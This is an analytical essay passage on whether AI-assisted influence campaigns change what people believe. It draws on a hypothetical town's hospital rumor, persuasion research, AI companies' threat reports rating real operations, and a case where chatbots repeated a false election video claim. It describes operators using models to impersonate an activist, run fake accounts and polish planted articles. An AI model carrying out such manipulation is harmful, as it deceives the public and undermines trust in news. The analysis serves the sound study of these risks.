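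The companies' tests differ in the same way. Google DeepMind's large study measured what people believed and did after a conversation, and the company used the same methods to assess Gemini 3 Pro before release. Google DeepMind (2026) said it would study agentic capabilities next. Anthropic has tested agents but not their effect on people. No one has combined the two kinds of test, so we have evidence that a model can influence people in conversation and that another model can run a simulated campaign, but no direct evidence that a campaign run by a model influences people.

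European rules make it harder for developers to stop assessing manipulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, but they define their own risk tiers. OpenAI signed the Code, so it must still assess manipulation for the European market even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Because each developer writes its own tiers, two companies could test equally capable models and reach different conclusions while both follow the rules.

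All these thresholds are designed for large-scale harm, so a local rumor could easily fall below them. A model might find Marlbeck's grievance and write a false story that fits it perfectly, which a resident then posts by hand from a single account. The model would have automated almost none of a campaign's infrastructure, and a town of 60,000 people is small by the standards of severe harm. A model could also run hundreds of accounts without human help and meet Tier 2's operational standard with messages that have no particular relevance to people in Marlbeck.

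## Whether better-made rumors change what people believe at scale

A language model that runs a nearly perfect campaign on a simulated network may still change few minds in a real town. The false story about the maternity ward has to reach people in Marlbeck and change what they would otherwise have believed. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that AI does little to make either more likely, and that fears about its effect on misinformation are "overblown". They give four reasons: false content is already plentiful, people's demand and attention limit how much of it they consume, poor quality seldom holds it back, and personalization adds little.

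### The skeptical argument

False content was cheap to make before AI, and most of it went unnoticed. Simon and colleagues conclude that a larger supply matters only if people want misinformation they can't already find. Later evidence fits that conclusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. In one, a French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites. Most of the content Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

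But even if false content is plentiful in general, there may be little about Marlbeck. On the day the hospital announces the closure, residents want an explanation and no false one exists yet. The skeptics can partly answer this by arguing that the details of a false story matter less than the broad narrative it supports. A resident who already distrusts the council can make do with an old story about official lies. People also make up explanations themselves, as they did within hours in Southport. The premise that false content is already plentiful is weakest for an outsider who would never have written about Marlbeck without a model.

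Simon and colleagues argue that demand is the real limit, citing studies in which the average internet user consumed very little misinformation and a small, very active group consumed most of it. People in that group tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online in every country, yet they are more popular in more corrupt ones. That comparison is less convincing, because people in corrupt countries have better reasons to suspect conspiracies and may also write more about them.

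Demand for rumors can also change quickly. The basic law of rumor predicts that it will jump when something important happens and nobody explains it, and a monthly average would hide a jump that lasted one evening. Even a small audience may be enough to do harm, since a few hundred people who believe a rumor can start a riot.

The skeptics point out that Photoshop has let people make convincing fakes for decades. Propagandists often don't bother, perhaps because a polished item can look less authentic. AI can also improve reliable news. Simon and colleagues cite an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for the harm to outweigh the benefit, because misinformation is rare. If it makes up 1% of what people read, they read 99 times as much reliable content, so a small increase in the appeal of reliable content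 offsets a large increase in the appeal of misinformation.

This calculation compares all misinformation with all reliable content. For a new claim about one hospital, there may be no reliable report to improve. Writing quality can also matter to editors even when it makes little difference to readers. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts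 Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Nobody knows how many of the articles editors would have accepted without AI's help.

Skeptics of personalization argue that reaching people costs more than writing to them, and that better text doesn't lower the cost of reaching them. Later large persuasion experiments support them, with an average gain from personalization of less than half a point. But those experiments did not test the choice of subject or long relationships. In 2023, Simon and colleagues dismissed the idea that chatbots might pose as real people, befriend individuals and then feed them misinformation as "entirely speculative". Anthropic has since found a similar operation, in which operators linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group had Claude copy the style of about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then used it to hold live political conversations with his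 contacts. The impersonating accounts also sent more than 30 contacts a made-up news headline. This shows that such operations are possible, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

### Exposure times effect

Much of this dispute is about two quantities that multiply:

impact = people exposed × average change in belief per person exposed

Suppose a false story about the ward, closely tailored to Marlbeck, circulates in one neighborhood group, while a regional newspaper runs a vague headline that makes the closure sound more sinister than it is.

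| Item | Residents who see it | Rise in belief | Extra believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored false story | 600 | 5 points | 30 |
| Misleading headline | 30,000 | 0.4 points | 120 |

The headline is less than a tenth as persuasive as the false story but creates four times as many believers. A better model that doubled the story's effect would still create only 60 believers, whereas an account with a larger following that showed the original story to 3,000 residents would create 150.

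The headline's effect would also be very hard to measure. If 10% of people already believed the claim, reliably detecting a rise of 0.4 percentage points would take a study of about 180,000 people, three times the population of Marlbeck.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) applied this reasoning to real data in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimating how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American users. They measured the effect of some links in experiments with 18,725 people, used crowd ratings and machine learning to estimate the effect of the rest, and used Facebook's records to find how many people had seen each one. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines, including mainstream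 stories about rare deaths after vaccination, had an estimated 46 times as much impact in total.

The estimate covers whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. Facebook also reduced the spread of flagged posts at the time, so the low exposure may partly reflect moderation rather than a lack of demand. Even so, a test for convincing falsehoods alone could miss most of the harm.

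Exposure can also vary far more than persuasive effect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one of them, and views ranged from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI considers follower counts the likely explanation, since the account with the least-viewed tweet had 827 followers and the account with the most-viewed had more than 600,000. Six tweets with different wording are weak evidence, but no persuasion experiment has found one text to be thousands of times as effective as another.

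Multiplying averages treats 100 people who each become slightly more suspicious as equal to one person who becomes certain, though the certain person may be the only one who acts. It also leaves out damage to trust in other reports. Simon and colleagues accept that politicians may gain a little by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, but they argue that this tactic worked before AI. They add that exaggerated warnings about AI can make people distrust accurate news.

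### Where reliable news is late or missing

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive news media. It also applies better to ordinary periods than to emergencies. In the first hours after an attack or a disaster, there may be no accurate report to compete with a false one, so the overall rarity of misinformation offers little protection.

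In some countries, that situation lasts much longer. Schroeder and colleagues describe African news systems with few resources, restricted journalists and uneven fact-checking. They acknowledge that low internet use limits how many people an online falsehood reaches directly. But many journalists, teachers and religious leaders have internet access and may pass on what they read. Radio was the most widely used news source across the 38 African countries that Afrobarometer surveyed in 2024–2025, and an online correction may not reach people who heard the claim on the radio.

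Another gap in the evidence is private groups, which studies of public posts and website visits largely leave out because outsiders can't count what people read in them. WhatsApp has become an important campaign tool in Ghana and Nigeria, according to research that Schroeder and colleagues cite. A message from a cousin may also carry more weight than one from a stranger. These are good reasons to doubt that the skeptics' figures apply everywhere, but they don't show that false rumors have larger effects in private groups.

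### AI swarms

In two 2026 papers, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and different groups of coauthors warn about "malicious AI swarms". In the later paper, Schroeder and colleagues define these as coordinated, persistent and adaptive systems of many AI agents that run influence operations. The agents keep stable identities, divide up the work and change their behavior in response to what happens. A person who uses a chatbot to write posts for 100 fake accounts is not running a swarm, because the accounts cannot learn or reorganize by themselves.

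Swarms of fake accounts could be effective despite the limits on attention that skeptics point to. Five hundred fake neighbors who agree that the council is lying could change what Marlbeck's residents think everyone else believes, even if the residents don't read more posts.

The idea that better-made rumors change what people believe at scale is still mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Experiments suggest that small open-weight models on ordinary computers can cut the time and cost of writing political posts in character, but nobody has tested them in a coordinated real-world campaign. The researchers expect people and AI to run such operations together at first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgment.

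The operation that impersonated the Iranian activist fits that description. Its operators shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, which let it keep producing content without a person directing every session, though a committee still approved the output. Posts from fake accounts also have to reach real people. Anthropic found a Kenyan operator who had Claude write tweets in batches of 50, meant to look like spontaneous public opinion, but the activity never got beyond the operator's own fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

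### A Russian campaign and its audience

The best evidence about real exposure predates modern language models. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to the posts in their Twitter feeds. One percent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts. Strong Republicans saw the most posts from these accounts, and everyone saw far more posts from domestic news media and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

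This finding supports the skeptics' view that false content mostly reaches people who already agree with it. But 1% of a sample this size is about 15 people, far too few to show what heavy exposure does. The study was also observational and covered only one platform, so it can't rule out small effects or effects elsewhere. It is good evidence against the claim that the Twitter campaign moved large numbers of voters, but weaker evidence about a rumor aimed at one town during a crisis.

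### How far AI-assisted operations have reached

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, the Brookings Institution's six-category measure of how far content spreads. In Category 1, content stays within one community on one platform. In Category 3, it has spread to several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, mainstream media have picked it up. The table shows some of the operations the companies reported in 2026.

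| Operation | Company | How it reached people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Anthropic | Fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | Anthropic | Its own sites and matching X accounts | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | Videos on several platforms | 3 |
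| Posts linked to Rybar | OpenAI | X and Telegram accounts, many with large followings | Top of 3 |
| Pro-Russian content in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily FM radio | 4 |
| Iranian articles under false bylines | OpenAI | Established online outlets | 4 |
| Russian front organization in Latin America | OpenAI | Planted stories and forged documents | 5 |

The Malaysian platform tailored its messages most systematically. It used census and electoral data to target divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, but Anthropic found no evidence that it reached real communities. The Bangladeshi operator asked for stories simple enough for "village people". Matching videos appeared on several platforms, but there was no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Tailoring evidently doesn't guarantee an audience, but these cases don't show that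 it is useless, because we can't tell whether unseen messages would have worked.

The operation with the highest rating seems to have depended least on AI-written posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a fake research center that Russian operators ran in Latin America. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to Bot Mutiny, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign content, though they did use it for some forged documents and audio scripts. Antoniuk reports that some of their false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

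The operators also claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, Peru, posing as the regional education authority. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some including a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This is a real case of a falsehood reaching more people by exploiting an old grievance. However, people rather than a model appear to have chosen the grievance. OpenAI also warns that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

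OpenAI says that, across the 30 operations it has exposed, those that placed content in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach when state media distributed the content. Part of this pattern is true by definition on the Breakout Scale, because an operation enters Category 4 by breaking into mainstream media. The Rybar tweets, whose views varied with follower counts, are better evidence that distribution matters.

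Full Fact's study of AI-made misinformation in Britain covered 112 items, which people saw tens of millions of times. Analysts judged 94 of them substantively false or misleading. Full Fact says more people in the UK are now exposed to such material than ever before, which is plausible, but a sample from one period can't establish a trend.

### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic US Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika and other researchers linked the video to the Russian operation Storm-1516, which had made a similar false accusation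 against another Democrat, Tim Walz, in the previous election.

The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. So did Google's AI Overview, which cited sources that did not mention the matter. Both companies had announced election safeguards the month before. The likely cause was a data void, meaning that little reliable information on the subject existed yet. Anyone can fill such a gap by publishing early, and a chatbot that searches the web may then find nothing else.

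This is the clearest recent challenge to the skeptics' premise that AI does little to help false content reach people. A chatbot can repeat a claim to someone who has never seen the original post, and present it as an answer instead of a stranger's accusation. On a local subject such as Marlbeck's maternity ward, a data void could last for weeks. This could happen without the operators planning it, and the Council on Foreign Relations says it isn't clear that they did.

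The chatbots' contribution is unknown. NewsGuard's test shows how the chatbots answered, but not how many voters asked them. Many who did ask had probably already heard the accusation. No one has measured how many of the video's viewers believed it or changed their vote.

### What these records cannot show

Threat reports cover only the operations that a company finds, and they mostly miss those run on open-weight models. Anthropic says it can't directly observe what happens once an operation goes live, and that it chose its cases because they were notable, not typical. It also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach partly reflects its intervention.

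Undetected operations can badly distort estimates of the success rate. Suppose 80 operations are clumsy and never find an audience, while 20 are careful and half of those succeed. A company catches 60 of the clumsy ones and 4 of the careful ones, including 2 that succeeded. The success rate in its records is 2 in 64, or about 3%, when the true rate is 10%. The recorded rate could also be too high if successful operations attract more attention and are easier to catch.

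Searching platforms directly for AI-written campaigns could help. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) combined a detector of AI text with patterns across users, times and topics. In data from the 2024 US presidential election, the method detected increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. But ordinary campaigners also use AI, and detecting a coordinated post doesn't show whether anyone believed it.

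Even a complete list of operations would lack a control group. If 40% of Marlbeck believes a false story after a campaign, the campaign may have persuaded many of those people or repeated what they already thought. View counts don't show which happened, and operators can fake them. Users of the Malaysian platform could choose how many artificial views a target would receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

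The ratings also involve judgment. In October 2024, OpenAI put the Stop News operation in Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, its main X account had only 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets.

Finally, these companies are reporting on misuse of their own products. A company that wants to keep selling its model benefits from finding that misuse had little impact, and a dramatic case that it stopped makes its safeguards look good. Outsiders can check some of this. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic, and anyone can confirm that a planted article exists. But outsiders can't check how many operations a company missed or decided not to publish.
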